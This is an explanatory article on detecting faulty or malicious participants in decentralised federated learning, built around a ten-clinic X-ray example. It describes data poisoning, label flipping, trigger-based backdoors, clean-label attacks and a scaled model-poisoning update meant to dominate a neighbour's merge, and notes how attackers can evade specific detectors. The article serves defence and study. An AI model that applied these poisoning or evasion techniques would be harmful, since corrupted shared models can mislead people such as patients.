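# Detecting Malicious or Faulty Participants in Decentralised Federated Learning: Data Checks and Model-Performance Monitoring

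## How decentralised federated learning works and how participants fail

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the trained copy or the change to it. In the original design, a central server collects and combines these contributions. Decentralised federated learning has no central server. The parties (participants, or nodes) send their models directly to a few others, their neighbours, and each party combines the models it receives.

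Without a central server, nobody can monitor every participant's contributions. Neighbours have to detect a participant that has faulty data or is malicious, and they have to do so without seeing its data. Researchers mainly use two approaches, which are searching training data for anomalies and monitoring model performance. Comparing model parameters falls between the two.

### From a server to a network

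*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with smartphones in mind, where the useful data (typed messages, photographs) are private. A model here is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random selection of phones. Each phone adjusts them by gradient descent, a series of small steps that lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on that phone's data. The phones return the adjusted parameters and the server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more training examples.

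Averaging the parameters of two models does not always produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the resulting model performed badly. When both started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a much lower loss on the full training set than either original model. Federated learning relies on this effect, so participants begin each round from the same model or nearly the same one. An update that lies far from the others can still spoil the average, whatever its cause.

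The server is a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck, as *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) explains, and an attacker who takes it over can compromise the whole application. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that removing the server reduces the load on the busiest node, because a server has to communicate with every node in every round, while a node in a decentralised network communicates only with its neighbours. On slow networks, training ran up to ten times faster without a server. Someone still has to make central decisions, such as choosing the model and the training settings, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, raises the question of who is responsible for debugging when something does not work.

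### One round of training

The algorithm of Lian and colleagues is still the usual starting point. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, build on it and run each round in this order:

1. Each node takes some steps of gradient descent on its own data.
2. It sends the resulting model to its neighbours.
3. It receives theirs.
4. It merges them, replacing its model with a weighted average of its own and the ones it received.

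Written out, the merge is

new model of node i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × (model of node j)

where the sum runs over all nodes, and the models on the right are those that step 1 produced. The weight Wᵢⱼ sets how much node j can affect node i. It is zero when the two have no link, and the weights in each node's sum add up to one. The pattern of links is the network graph. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes merging with direct neighbours only as the mainstream practice, though in some designs every node broadcasts to all the others.

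Suppose that ten clinics train a model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "clear". The clinics are numbered 1 to 10 around a circle, and each is linked to four neighbours, the two nearest on either side. Each clinic merges its own model with its neighbours' models, giving all five equal weight. Two of the clinics are bad. At clinic 3, a fault in the software that exports patient records scrambles the labels, so that X-rays carry other patients' diagnoses. Clinic 7 deliberately plants a backdoor that makes the model output "clear" for any X-ray with a small white square in the corner, whatever the lungs look like.

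If we ignore the training between merges, we can easily trace how a bad model spreads around the circle. After one merge, clinic 7's model makes up a fifth of the model at clinics 5, 6, 8 and 9. After the second, it makes up 8 per cent of the model at clinic 10, which has no link to clinic 7 but takes a fifth of its model from each of clinics 8 and 9. After the third, every clinic's model contains part of clinic 7's. Clinic 5 is in the worst position because it neighbours both bad clinics, 3 and 7. Their models make up two fifths of what it merges, even though only two of the ten clinics are bad.

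How fast the models mix depends on the graph's spectral gap, and *Air-Plan* (2026) notes that convergence critically depends on it. For the ten clinics the gap is 0.35, so each merge cuts the remaining disagreement between their models to at most 65 per cent of what it was. If each clinic were linked to only one clinic on either side, with weights of a third, that figure would be 87 per cent. Denser graphs reach agreement in fewer rounds but require more messages. They also spread a bad update sooner, although each neighbour then has a smaller weight.

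### Skewed data

Clinics see different kinds of patients. Suppose clinic 9 is a specialist lung centre where nearly every X-ray shows disease. Its training pulls the model towards "pneumonia", even though its data are good. Data are skewed, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when their make-up differs between participants. Participants may differ in the share of each class, in how the inputs look (for instance, because they use different makes of X-ray machine) or in how many examples they have. Skew is the main reason detection is hard, because it makes honest updates differ from one another too.

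Researchers seldom have real clinics' records, so they divide a public dataset unevenly. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew each simulated participant's class mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of proportions that add up to one. The parameter α (alpha) controls the skew, from a single class per participant as α approaches zero to the same mix for everyone as it approaches infinity. Their experiment had 100 participants, each holding 500 photographs from a ten-class dataset. In the most skewed setting, ordinary federated averaging reached only 30.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.0 per cent for training on pooled data. Changing the server's averaging step raised the federated accuracy to 76.9 per cent.

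A different procedure divides the data one class at a time, with a separate random draw for each class. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five participants, in which one draw could assign them 15, 52, 10, 20 and 3 per cent of a class. This procedure gives participants datasets of different sizes as well as different class mixes. The same α can therefore describe different splits in different papers. Hsu and colleagues also multiply α by the overall share of each class. With ten equally common classes, their α of 1 gives each class a parameter of 0.1. A paper that sets the parameter to 1 for each class directly has much milder skew.

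Nguyen and colleagues warn that experiments with a fixed Dirichlet α tend to overestimate accuracy and stability, because they mainly vary the class proportions and leave out other real variation, such as many participants with very little data. They recommend splitting data by its real origin (hospital, device, user) where possible. The same caution probably applies to detectors, whose false-alarm rates may be lower on a Dirichlet split than in a network of real clinics.

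### Faults and attacks

Engineers call a component Byzantine if it behaves arbitrarily, rather than only crashing, failing to respond or responding at the wrong time. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a temporary malfunction can cause such behaviour, so a Byzantine participant is not necessarily malicious. The failures relevant here differ mainly in whether the damage enters through the data, the update or the way a participant takes part.

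Much of the damage to data is accidental. A sensor may be noisy, or a user may tap the wrong button and record a wrong label. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also describes bugs in the software that prepares the data, such as one that inverts the pixels of every image. An engineer in a data centre would find such a bug with ordinary analysis tools, but in a federated system nobody outside the participant can inspect the data. Clinic 3 is a case of this kind.

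In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training examples so that ordinary training yields a harmful model. One form is label flipping, in which the attacker keeps the inputs but changes their labels, either at random or from one chosen class to another. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an on-off variant, in which the attacker behaves well to build trust, flips labels for a while, and then behaves well again.

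A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when the input carries a particular trigger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) planted one by altering only training data. In gossip learning, nodes send their models to neighbours without a common round, and each receiver merges a model when it arrives. The attackers stamped a nine-pixel pattern on 20 per cent of their images of handwritten digits and labelled those images as zeros. When 30 per cent of the nodes were attackers and nodes sent each model in many pieces, honest nodes' models classified 10 to 20 per cent of stamped images as zeros, about 10 to 20 times as many as without the attack. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. In a network with a few large hubs, placing the attackers at the best-connected nodes rather than at random raised the share of stamped images classified as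 zeros by 48 per cent on average. In a network with more evenly spread links, the difference was about 1 per cent. The study used simple models and unskewed data, and against neural networks a single attacker can be enough.

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself before sending it, for example by reversing its direction, and doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Suppose clinic 7 wants a neighbour's merge to produce its backdoored model B, and the other models in that merge are all close to some model M. Clinic 7's model counts for only one fifth of the merge, so it sends M + 5 × (B − M) to compensate. Four fifths of M plus one fifth of this model equals B, so the merged result is close to B. An update five times the normal size is easy to spot. Subtler attacks choose values within the spread of the honest updates, and Li and colleagues describe several designed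 to evade particular defences.

Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data end up as an altered update. It is probably a weaker attack; *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures this but reports no known proof. Even so, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that defences against arbitrary updates are, in a precise sense, also optimal against data poisoning. They also showed that when data are skewed, a few participants whose datasets can be wholly corrupted do more harm than participants whose datasets can be only partly corrupted.

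Some failures involve no bad data or tampered parameters. A free-rider takes the merged model but does little or no training in return, perhaps sending back what it received with some noise added. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under several identities, so its neighbours count it several times when they merge models. Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), whose reputation system *RepuNet* scores neighbours on their past conduct, add two abuses of the message traffic: sending models late, so that neighbours merge stale ones, and flooding neighbours with messages. A slow connection can also make an honest clinic's models late.

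The harm a bad participant can do also depends on how many participants there are. One bad phone among millions may have an insignificant effect, but one bad clinic among ten that all take part in every round can do serious harm.

### Why the effect does not reveal the intent

If a saboteur at clinic 3 had swapped the labels by hand and happened to produce the same file as the faulty software, training on it would have given the same update. Any test a neighbour could run on that update would return the same result in both cases. Faults and attacks overlap in what they do to a model even when the files differ, so no threshold on the amount of damage separates them.

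Judging participants by their share of wrong labels can mistake careless ones for attackers, because a careless participant may have more wrong labels than an attacker. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) simulates honest mislabelling by replacing 50 or 80 per cent of the labels at three in ten participants. It simulates an attack by having two in ten participants relabel class 1 as class 0 and leave every other class unchanged.

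Honest participants with skewed data make faults harder to identify. *FedPCA* (2025), a method for systems with a server, tries to distinguish mislabelled data from rare but valid data by using the loss and a dispersion score together. Participants with rare data have a high loss and low dispersion, while mislabelling produces a loss that is too high for the dispersion. This might help to avoid wrongly flagging clinic 9, but it would not show whether the wrong labels at clinic 3 were an accident. Someone would have to check the export software and its logs, or ask the staff, to find that out.

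### What a node can inspect

A detector can use only what its node can get at. For a clinic in the example this comes to the following.

| Item | Can the clinic inspect it? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training examples and labels | Yes, in full | Whether single examples look wrong or mislabelled |
| Its own model | Yes: parameters, outputs, internal activity | Accuracy and loss, before and after a merge |
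| Models from its neighbours | Yes, once they arrive | Size and direction of the update; behaviour on the clinic's own data |
| Message timing and volume | Yes | Late models, missing models, floods of messages |
| A neighbour's training data | Never | Nothing directly |

A data check searches training data for anomalous examples, and it applies only to the first row of the table. It has to run where the data are held. Clinic 3 can check its own records and would want to find the fault. Clinic 7 can run the same check and ignore the result, and its neighbours cannot tell.

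A performance check runs a model on chosen data and measures its accuracy, loss or internal activity. A clinic can check its own model and each model it receives. This requires validation data, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. These examples come from the clinic's own patients, so they reflect any skew in that group.

In update comparison, a node checks numerical properties of an update, such as its size and direction, without running the model on any data. This takes little computation and works even if the node has few labelled examples to spare.

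Some networks further limit what each node can inspect. Exchanged models can leak private information, so these networks use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several updates. A node that receives only the sum cannot test individual models. Other designs give nodes more information. For example, Biswas and colleagues assume that each node also knows its neighbours' neighbours and can exchange short messages with them.

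### Measuring a detector

In a simulation, the researcher knows which participants are bad and can score a detector against that knowledge. Suppose a detector examines all ten clinics. It correctly flags clinic 3, wrongly flags clinic 9, the honest lung centre, and misses clinic 7, which is bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 (clinic 3) | 1 (clinic 7) |
| Honest | 1 (clinic 9) | 7 |

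Recall is the share of bad participants that the detector flags, here 1 of 2, or 50 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest participants that it flags, here 1 of 8, or 12.5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged participants that are bad, here 1 of 2, or 50 per cent. For a data check, the same measures apply to individual examples instead of participants.

Precision depends heavily on how common bad participants are. In a network of 1,000 participants, 10 of them bad, the same detector flags 5 bad participants and about 124 honest ones. Precision falls to about 4 per cent, although recall and the false-positive rate have not changed.

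Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag participants who score above a threshold, so all three figures depend on that threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly picked bad participant scores higher than a randomly picked honest one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose clinic 3 has the highest score, followed by clinic 9, two other honest clinics, clinic 7, and then the remaining five. The two bad clinics and eight honest ones form 16 bad-honest pairs. Clinic 3 scores higher in all 8 of its pairs and clinic 7 in 5 of its 8, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Any threshold low enough to catch clinic 7 would also flag three honest clinics.

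Attack success rate measures harm to the model as the share of relevant test inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wants. For clinic 7's backdoor, the relevant inputs are X-rays that show pneumonia and carry the white square. If the model outputs "clear" on 150 out of 200, the rate is 75 per cent. The test must exclude X-rays of healthy lungs, because "clear" is the right answer for them; Pham and colleagues removed the real zeros from their test images for the same reason. Running the same 200 X-rays without the square also helps. If the model still misses pneumonia in 10 of them, ordinary error may account for 5 of the 75 percentage points.

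## Finding corrupted examples in a participant's training data

When a participant runs a data check on its own training data, the steps are usually these:

1. Compute a suspicion score for each example.
2. Set a threshold.
3. Inspect the examples that score above it.
4. Correct those examples, give them less weight in training, or drop them.

A data check can help a participant like Clinic 3, where faulty export software attaches other patients' diagnoses to X-rays. The staff want to find the fault, and a radiologist can see from fifty flagged X-rays that the labels are wrong. If the clinic exported all fifty after the same software update, the cause is fairly clear too. Whether the check flags the right X-rays depends mostly on the score it uses, because different scores respond to different kinds of damage.

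### Odd inputs

One kind of score measures how far an example lies from the others. When each example consists of a few measurements, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the example's list of measurements, and μ is the list of average values for those measurements. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. The distance can therefore detect unusual combinations of values. An age of 3 years and a height of 175 cm are both common in patient records, but a patient with both would have a very large distance.

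Images have too many pixels for this to work well directly. A participant can instead train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Each image's score is its reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. An autoencoder trained on normal X-rays rebuilds new normal X-rays well and most other images badly. If a bug inverted the pixels of a few X-rays, they would probably stand out. But if it inverted all of them before training, the autoencoder would learn to rebuild inverted X-rays, and none would stand out.

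The security company F-Secure used distance-based detection to protect a model that detects suspicious program launches, such as a word processor starting a command prompt. Each customer's computer counts how often each program launches each other program, and a server adds up the counts. An attacker can make a suspicious launch look common by submitting false counts. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, described each computer's counts by 18 features, which measure how much of its activity consists of rare launches. They had no real attacks to learn from, so they used only clean submissions to fit an elliptic envelope, which draws an ellipse (in 18 dimensions) around most of the data and flags whatever falls outside. The user sets the threshold by choosing what share of the training data should fall outside.

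*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports that the envelope caught all 1,000 poisoned submissions among 3,149 in simulations. For one type of attack, about one flag in six was false. F-Secure then ran the detector for three months on live submissions, over 40,000 a day, while no attack was under way. It flagged about 40 a day. The company investigated 20 computers it had flagged repeatedly. Fifteen were doing something unusual but legitimate, such as running server maintenance or installing new software, and one was doing nothing unusual. The other four were worth excluding: one was malfunctioning, one belonged to someone whose work probably included running malware, and two were undergoing security tests. An odd input is therefore a reason to investigate, and in a network with skewed data it will often be a rare but valid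 case.

None of these scores uses labels. At clinic 3 the X-rays themselves are normal, so a search for odd inputs would miss the fault.

### Uncertainty and loss

A classifier gives every class a probability, and two further scores come from these probabilities. The first is the entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Researchers often estimate it by Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the model several times on the same image and switching off a random part of the network each time. The expected entropy is the average over the T runs:

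expected entropy = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

A blurred or noisy image tends to have high expected entropy because the model is unsure in every run. A model can also be confident in each run but contradict itself between runs. If one run gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the next gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the expected entropy is only about 0.06. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the expected entropy, captures this disagreement. In this example it is about 0.64.

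The second score is the loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the example's label in the dataset. It is the only one of these scores that uses the label.

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten classes, and someone has changed the label on a photograph of a cat to "truck". The model gives the photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes.

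| Score | Label "cat" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log 0.90 = 0.11 | −log 0.02 = 3.91 |
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The flip raises the loss about 37-fold. The entropy stays the same because the photograph and the model's probabilities have not changed.

Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, tested whether this holds in federated training. Ten participants and a server trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house-number digits). In the corrupted runs, two, four, six or eight participants had 20, 40 or 60 per cent of their examples corrupted. The corruption was either label flips, which gave an example a random wrong label and kept that label in every round, or random noise added to the images. There were 450 runs of 50 rounds each, including clean runs for comparison, across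 three levels of skew and three random seeds.

Every participant scored its own examples with the current shared model. Scott and colleagues then measured, within each corrupt participant, how well each score ranked corrupted examples above clean ones. The average AUCs were:

| Corruption | Dataset | Loss | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Label flips | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.50 |
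| Image noise | CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Image noise | SVHN | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The other uncertainty scores, including mutual information, did no better than guessing on label flips. On noisy images, expected entropy did slightly better than loss, but consistently so only when at least four participants were corrupt. An AUC of 0.67 is also weak, so a reviewer working down the list would see many clean images among the noisy ones.

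If a participant can compute only one score, the loss is the better choice based on these results, because label flips did far more harm than image noise. With eight corrupt participants and 60 per cent of their labels flipped, accuracy on clean test images fell from 69.7 to 31.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 93.2 to 59.5 per cent on SVHN. Image noise slightly raised accuracy, probably because it worked like augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. However, the experiment used only one strength of noise, and heavier noise might do damage.

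The loss became less reliable as wrong labels spread. Its AUC fell from 0.93 in the mildest setting to 0.70 in the worst on CIFAR-10, and from 0.98 to 0.86 on SVHN, likely because training on wrong labels gradually raises the probability the model gives them.

### Ranking examples or ranking participants

The participant with the worst average score over its data is not necessarily the corrupt one, because averages can differ between participants even when all data are clean. Scott and colleagues ranked participants by average score and added a control. They took the participants that were corrupt in one set of runs and ranked the same participants in runs where all data were clean. If the participants had been alike, the AUC would have been close to 0.5. Instead, it lay between 0.36 and 0.67 on CIFAR-10, depending on the score, and between 0.45 and 0.66 on SVHN.

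These differences come from skew. Some classes are harder to tell apart than others, so a participant with many hard examples has high entropy and loss even if its data are clean. Clinic 9, the specialist lung centre, might well rank as more suspicious than clinic 3. Comparing examples within one participant largely avoids the problem, because the corrupted and clean examples come from the same class mix and the same model scores them. Accuracy on a participant's own labels did rank participants with flipped labels well, but neighbours would have to trust the participant to report that figure truthfully.

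The server in this experiment averaged the models and received summary figures. The participants computed all the scores for individual examples, so a node without a server can run the within-participant check unchanged, using its current merged model. It cannot compare its scores directly with its neighbours' because their models differ. It may also learn its own wrong labels sooner, because its own model has more weight in each merge. In the ten-clinic network that weight is a fifth, compared with a tenth if a server averaged all ten models equally.

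### Wrong labels that the model has learned

A large enough network that trains for long enough will memorise wrong labels, and the loss on those examples then looks normal. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40 per cent of the images. After two passes through the data, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.98. After 40 passes, the model had learned 99 per cent of the wrong labels and the AUC had fallen to 0.76.

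One remedy is to score each label with a model that never trained on it. This is the basis of confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed. The participant divides its data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to score the fourth, and repeats this until every example has a score. Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability that the models give the class over all examples labelled with it. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the example as probably belonging there. (If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable class wins.)

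Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for "pneumonia" and 0.90 for "clear". An X-ray labelled "clear" counts as a likely error if the model gives it a 0.85 probability of pneumonia, but not if the probability is 0.70, even though the model still predicts pneumonia. Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about some classes than others, which is common when one class is rare. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find label errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition, which real annotators often violate, is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so that a faint pneumonia is no more likely to be mislabelled than an obvious one.

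Confident learning can miss most of the label errors that occur in real data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents by hand, then tested confident learning on the 40,000 in the test set, of which 11.8 per cent had wrong or doubtful labels. Across eleven models, the method found 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of the bad labels, and 39.7 to 57.1 per cent of its flags were correct. The most accurate model found the fewest bad labels, plausibly because the training documents contained the same kinds of mistake and that model had learned them best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats the method's flags as candidates for people to check, which seems right given these figures.

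Dividing the data also leaves less for each model to learn from, which is a problem for participants with little data. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, avoid this problem by training the scoring models across the whole federation. Each of 20 participants splits its data into two halves. Together, the participants train one shared model on the first halves and another on the second halves, and each model scores the halves it has not seen. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a model trained on the wrong labels reproduced 59.2 per cent of them, while the model that had not seen them reproduced 0.6 per cent.

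That second model has the opposite fault, because it also doubts correct labels on difficult images. With a cut-off at a probability of 0.5, it rejected 70.9 per cent of the correct labels on CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues correct for this with an estimate of how each participant makes mistakes. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the label is right = model's odds for the label × participant factor

The factor divides how often the participant labels examples of this class correctly by how often it gives the same label to examples of the other likely classes. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.05, which is odds of about 0.053, and the participant mislabels 40 per cent of its examples. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 99 other classes, this particular mistake is rare, so the factor is about 148 and the label has an 89 per cent chance of being right. If the participant regularly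 confuses exactly these classes, the factor is about 1.5 and the chance is 7 per cent. With this correction, the method rejected 11.7 per cent of correct labels and accepted 8.4 per cent of wrong ones.

A network without a server could do the same, but neighbours would have to exchange two scoring models before training the main one. A node could not use a neighbour's latest model for an independent check, because the node's own labels have already influenced that model through earlier merges.

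Li, Fan and colleagues look for traces of the true class in a model that has already memorised the wrong label. For each example, they compute the gradient, which shows how much each parameter would have to change to lower the loss. Memorising a label makes the gradient small but leaves much of its pattern in place. The check divides out the size, compares the pattern with the average pattern for each class, and finds the closest class other than the current label. It then recomputes the pattern with that class as the label and flags the example if the new label fits better. On the human-labelled data, the AUC stayed at about 0.96 after 40 passes. On the noisiest human-labelled datasets, 94 to 98 per cent of the flags were correct, but they covered only 31 to 72 per cent of the wrong labels. Most of the missed errors were between classes that are easy to confuse.

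Consistent flips are harder to find than random ones. If 60 per cent of the cats in a ten-class dataset receive random wrong labels, 40 per cent are still labelled "cat" and each wrong class gets under 7 per cent, so a model can still learn what a cat is. If the same 60 per cent are all labelled "dog", more cats are labelled "dog" than "cat". Scott and colleagues tested only random flips, and their AUCs for loss would probably be lower for consistent ones. Li, Fan and colleagues moved 40 per cent of the labels in the affected classes to one fixed, similar class. On CIFAR-100, their gradient check separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for confident learning.

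If a clinic labels every pneumonia X-ray "clear", nothing in its own data contradicts the error. A model trained mostly on other clinics' data might reveal it, provided those clinics do not make the same mistake. Peng and colleagues found that some shared mistakes go undetected. On images labelled by people, whose mistakes recur across participants, a model that had not been trained on the labels still reproduced 12 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones.

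### Examples that carry a trigger

To plant a backdoor like clinic 7's, someone can stamp a white square on pneumonia X-rays and label them "clear". A clinic may hold such images unknowingly, for example because it bought part of its dataset or hired a firm to label it. Once the model has learned the trigger, it labels these images "clear" with high confidence, so their loss and entropy are not unusual.

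Activation clustering looks inside the model instead. As *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains, the model gives clean and stamped images the same label for different reasons. It classifies a healthy lung as "clear" because of how the lung looks, and a stamped image because of the square. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
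2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers from which the model computes its final answer.
3. Group the images by label.
4. Reduce each image's activations to a few dimensions, since clustering works badly in very many. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, includes this step.
5. Split each group into two clusters.

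*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means, the usual clustering algorithm, produces two clusters whether or not the data are poisoned. A second test is therefore needed to determine whether one cluster is suspicious, for instance because it is much smaller than the other. A clinic that uses two makes of X-ray machine could have two natural clusters and no backdoor, so someone should look at the images before dropping any.

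How well detection works depends heavily on the attack. In a comparison of detectors in *RPP* (2026), activation clustering caught 97.8 per cent of the poisoned examples from BadNets, which adds a visible patch to images, and wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of clean ones. It caught 23.1 per cent of those from WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. Against Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct, it caught 9.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 26.7 per cent of clean examples, which is worse than picking images at random. Another detector, ASSET, caught 92.1 per cent of the Narcissus examples but only 52.9 per cent of those from an attack called Sleeper Agent.

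Narcissus is a clean-label attack. In the clinics' case, an attacker could put the white square only on X-rays of healthy lungs, which are correctly labelled "clear". The model may still learn to associate the square with "clear", and a radiologist checking the labels would find no error. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that label-based checks are most reliable against wrongly labelled poison and need other defences alongside them. It also describes Deep k-NN, which flags an example if most of its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation have other labels. Deep k-NN caught nearly all the examples in some older clean-label attacks, but an attacker can evade it by making the poisoned examples resemble their labelled class in that representation.

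### Correcting, down-weighting or dropping

A participant's simplest response to flagged examples is to drop them, which can help a great deal. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained models without the examples their check flagged. Accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Dropping the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points either way.

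Removing flagged examples is riskier when the flags are often wrong. Peng and colleagues tested a federated version of confident learning in which each participant removed the examples it flagged as mislabelled. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.8 to 78.9 per cent but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 40.7 to 22.2 per cent. CIFAR-100 has few examples per class, and the method probably removed too many good ones. The same could happen to a clinic's examples of rare diseases.

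Automatic relabelling seems more attractive because it keeps the image, but the method must identify the right class as well as detect the wrong label. Across the settings, the gradient check suggested the true class for a median of 73 per cent of wrong labels. *FedSIR* (2026) tries to improve on this by identifying participants with clean data, then using their representation of each class to relabel the other participants' examples. Peng and colleagues got better results by keeping all the labels and giving doubtful ones less weight. When they relabelled instead, they scored 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points lower on CIFAR-100. For a clinic with a few hundred flagged X-rays, asking a radiologist to check them is probably better than any of these methods.

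### When the owner is dishonest

All of these checks rely on the owner of the data to run them and act on the results. They can expose accidental faults and tampering by a third party such as a labelling firm, but not an owner who lies. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a server can measure the level of mislabelling at each participant, but only "if clients can be trusted". Li, Fan and colleagues designed their check so that the owner can send an outside auditor a few numbers per example (24 for a ten-class dataset), and the auditor can use them to work out which examples to flag. This protects the owner's privacy, but the auditor still has to assume that the owner computed the numbers honestly and from the real training data.

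Attested execution removes part of that assumption. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot alter. The processor then signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program, and others can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the clinics agree on one program that loads the data, runs the check, trains the model and signs the result, clinic 5 could verify that clinic 7's update came from that program unaltered, and that the program trained on the same data it checked. The clinics must still trust the manufacturer and the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such protected areas.

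A zero-knowledge proof of training offers similar assurance through mathematics, with no special hardware. The owner first publishes a commitment to its dataset, a short code that ties the owner to those data without revealing them. After training, it publishes a proof that the agreed training steps, applied to the committed data and the agreed starting model, produce exactly this update. The proof can also cover the data check, for example by showing that no more than 2 per cent of examples scored above the threshold. A neighbour can verify the proof without seeing any X-rays. The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which usually makes it impractical for large networks.

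Both techniques show what a participant did with its data, but not that the data are true. Clinic 7 could stamp its white squares and change the labels, then commit to the altered dataset and train on it exactly as agreed, and the attestation or proof would be valid. If clinic 7 knows which check the program runs, it can also adjust the poisoned images beforehand until they pass. X-ray machines could sign each image as they take it, and radiologists could sign each diagnosis, which would make later changes detectable. The clinics would then have to trust the machines and the radiologists, and a signed diagnosis can still be wrong.

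Without attestation or a proof, clinic 7 could also leave its data clean and use model poisoning instead. It would then pass every data check, even one that an honest inspector ran on site, because the backdoor was never in the data. Clinic 5 would have to look for the backdoor in the model it receives.

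## Judging participants by the updates they send

Clinic 7 can keep its X-rays private and ignore its own data checks, but it has to send clinic 5 a model. The numbers in that model depend on which examples clinic 7 trained on, how it labelled them and whether it altered anything afterwards. In update comparison, clinic 5 uses only those numbers to look for signs of problems with the examples, labels or later changes.

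### Size, direction and distance

An update is a list of numbers u = (u₁, u₂, …), one for each parameter, giving the change that training made. The norm measures its size:

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Cosine similarity measures how far two updates point the same way, whatever their sizes. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

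The distance between two updates is ‖u − v‖, the norm of their difference.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and a typical honest update is (3, 4).

| Update | Norm | Cosine with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), honest | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), reversed | 5 | −1 | 10 |
| (9, 12), tripled | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| (5, 0), honest but from skewed data | 5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

A norm check misses the reversed update, and a cosine check misses the tripled one. A distance check catches both but gives them the same score, although they need different treatment. A node could shrink the tripled update to normal size and use it, but the reversed update would still point the wrong way after shrinking. The last row limits how strict a distance check can be. The threshold must be above 4.5 to avoid flagging an honest participant, which also allows an attacker's update to deviate just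 as far.

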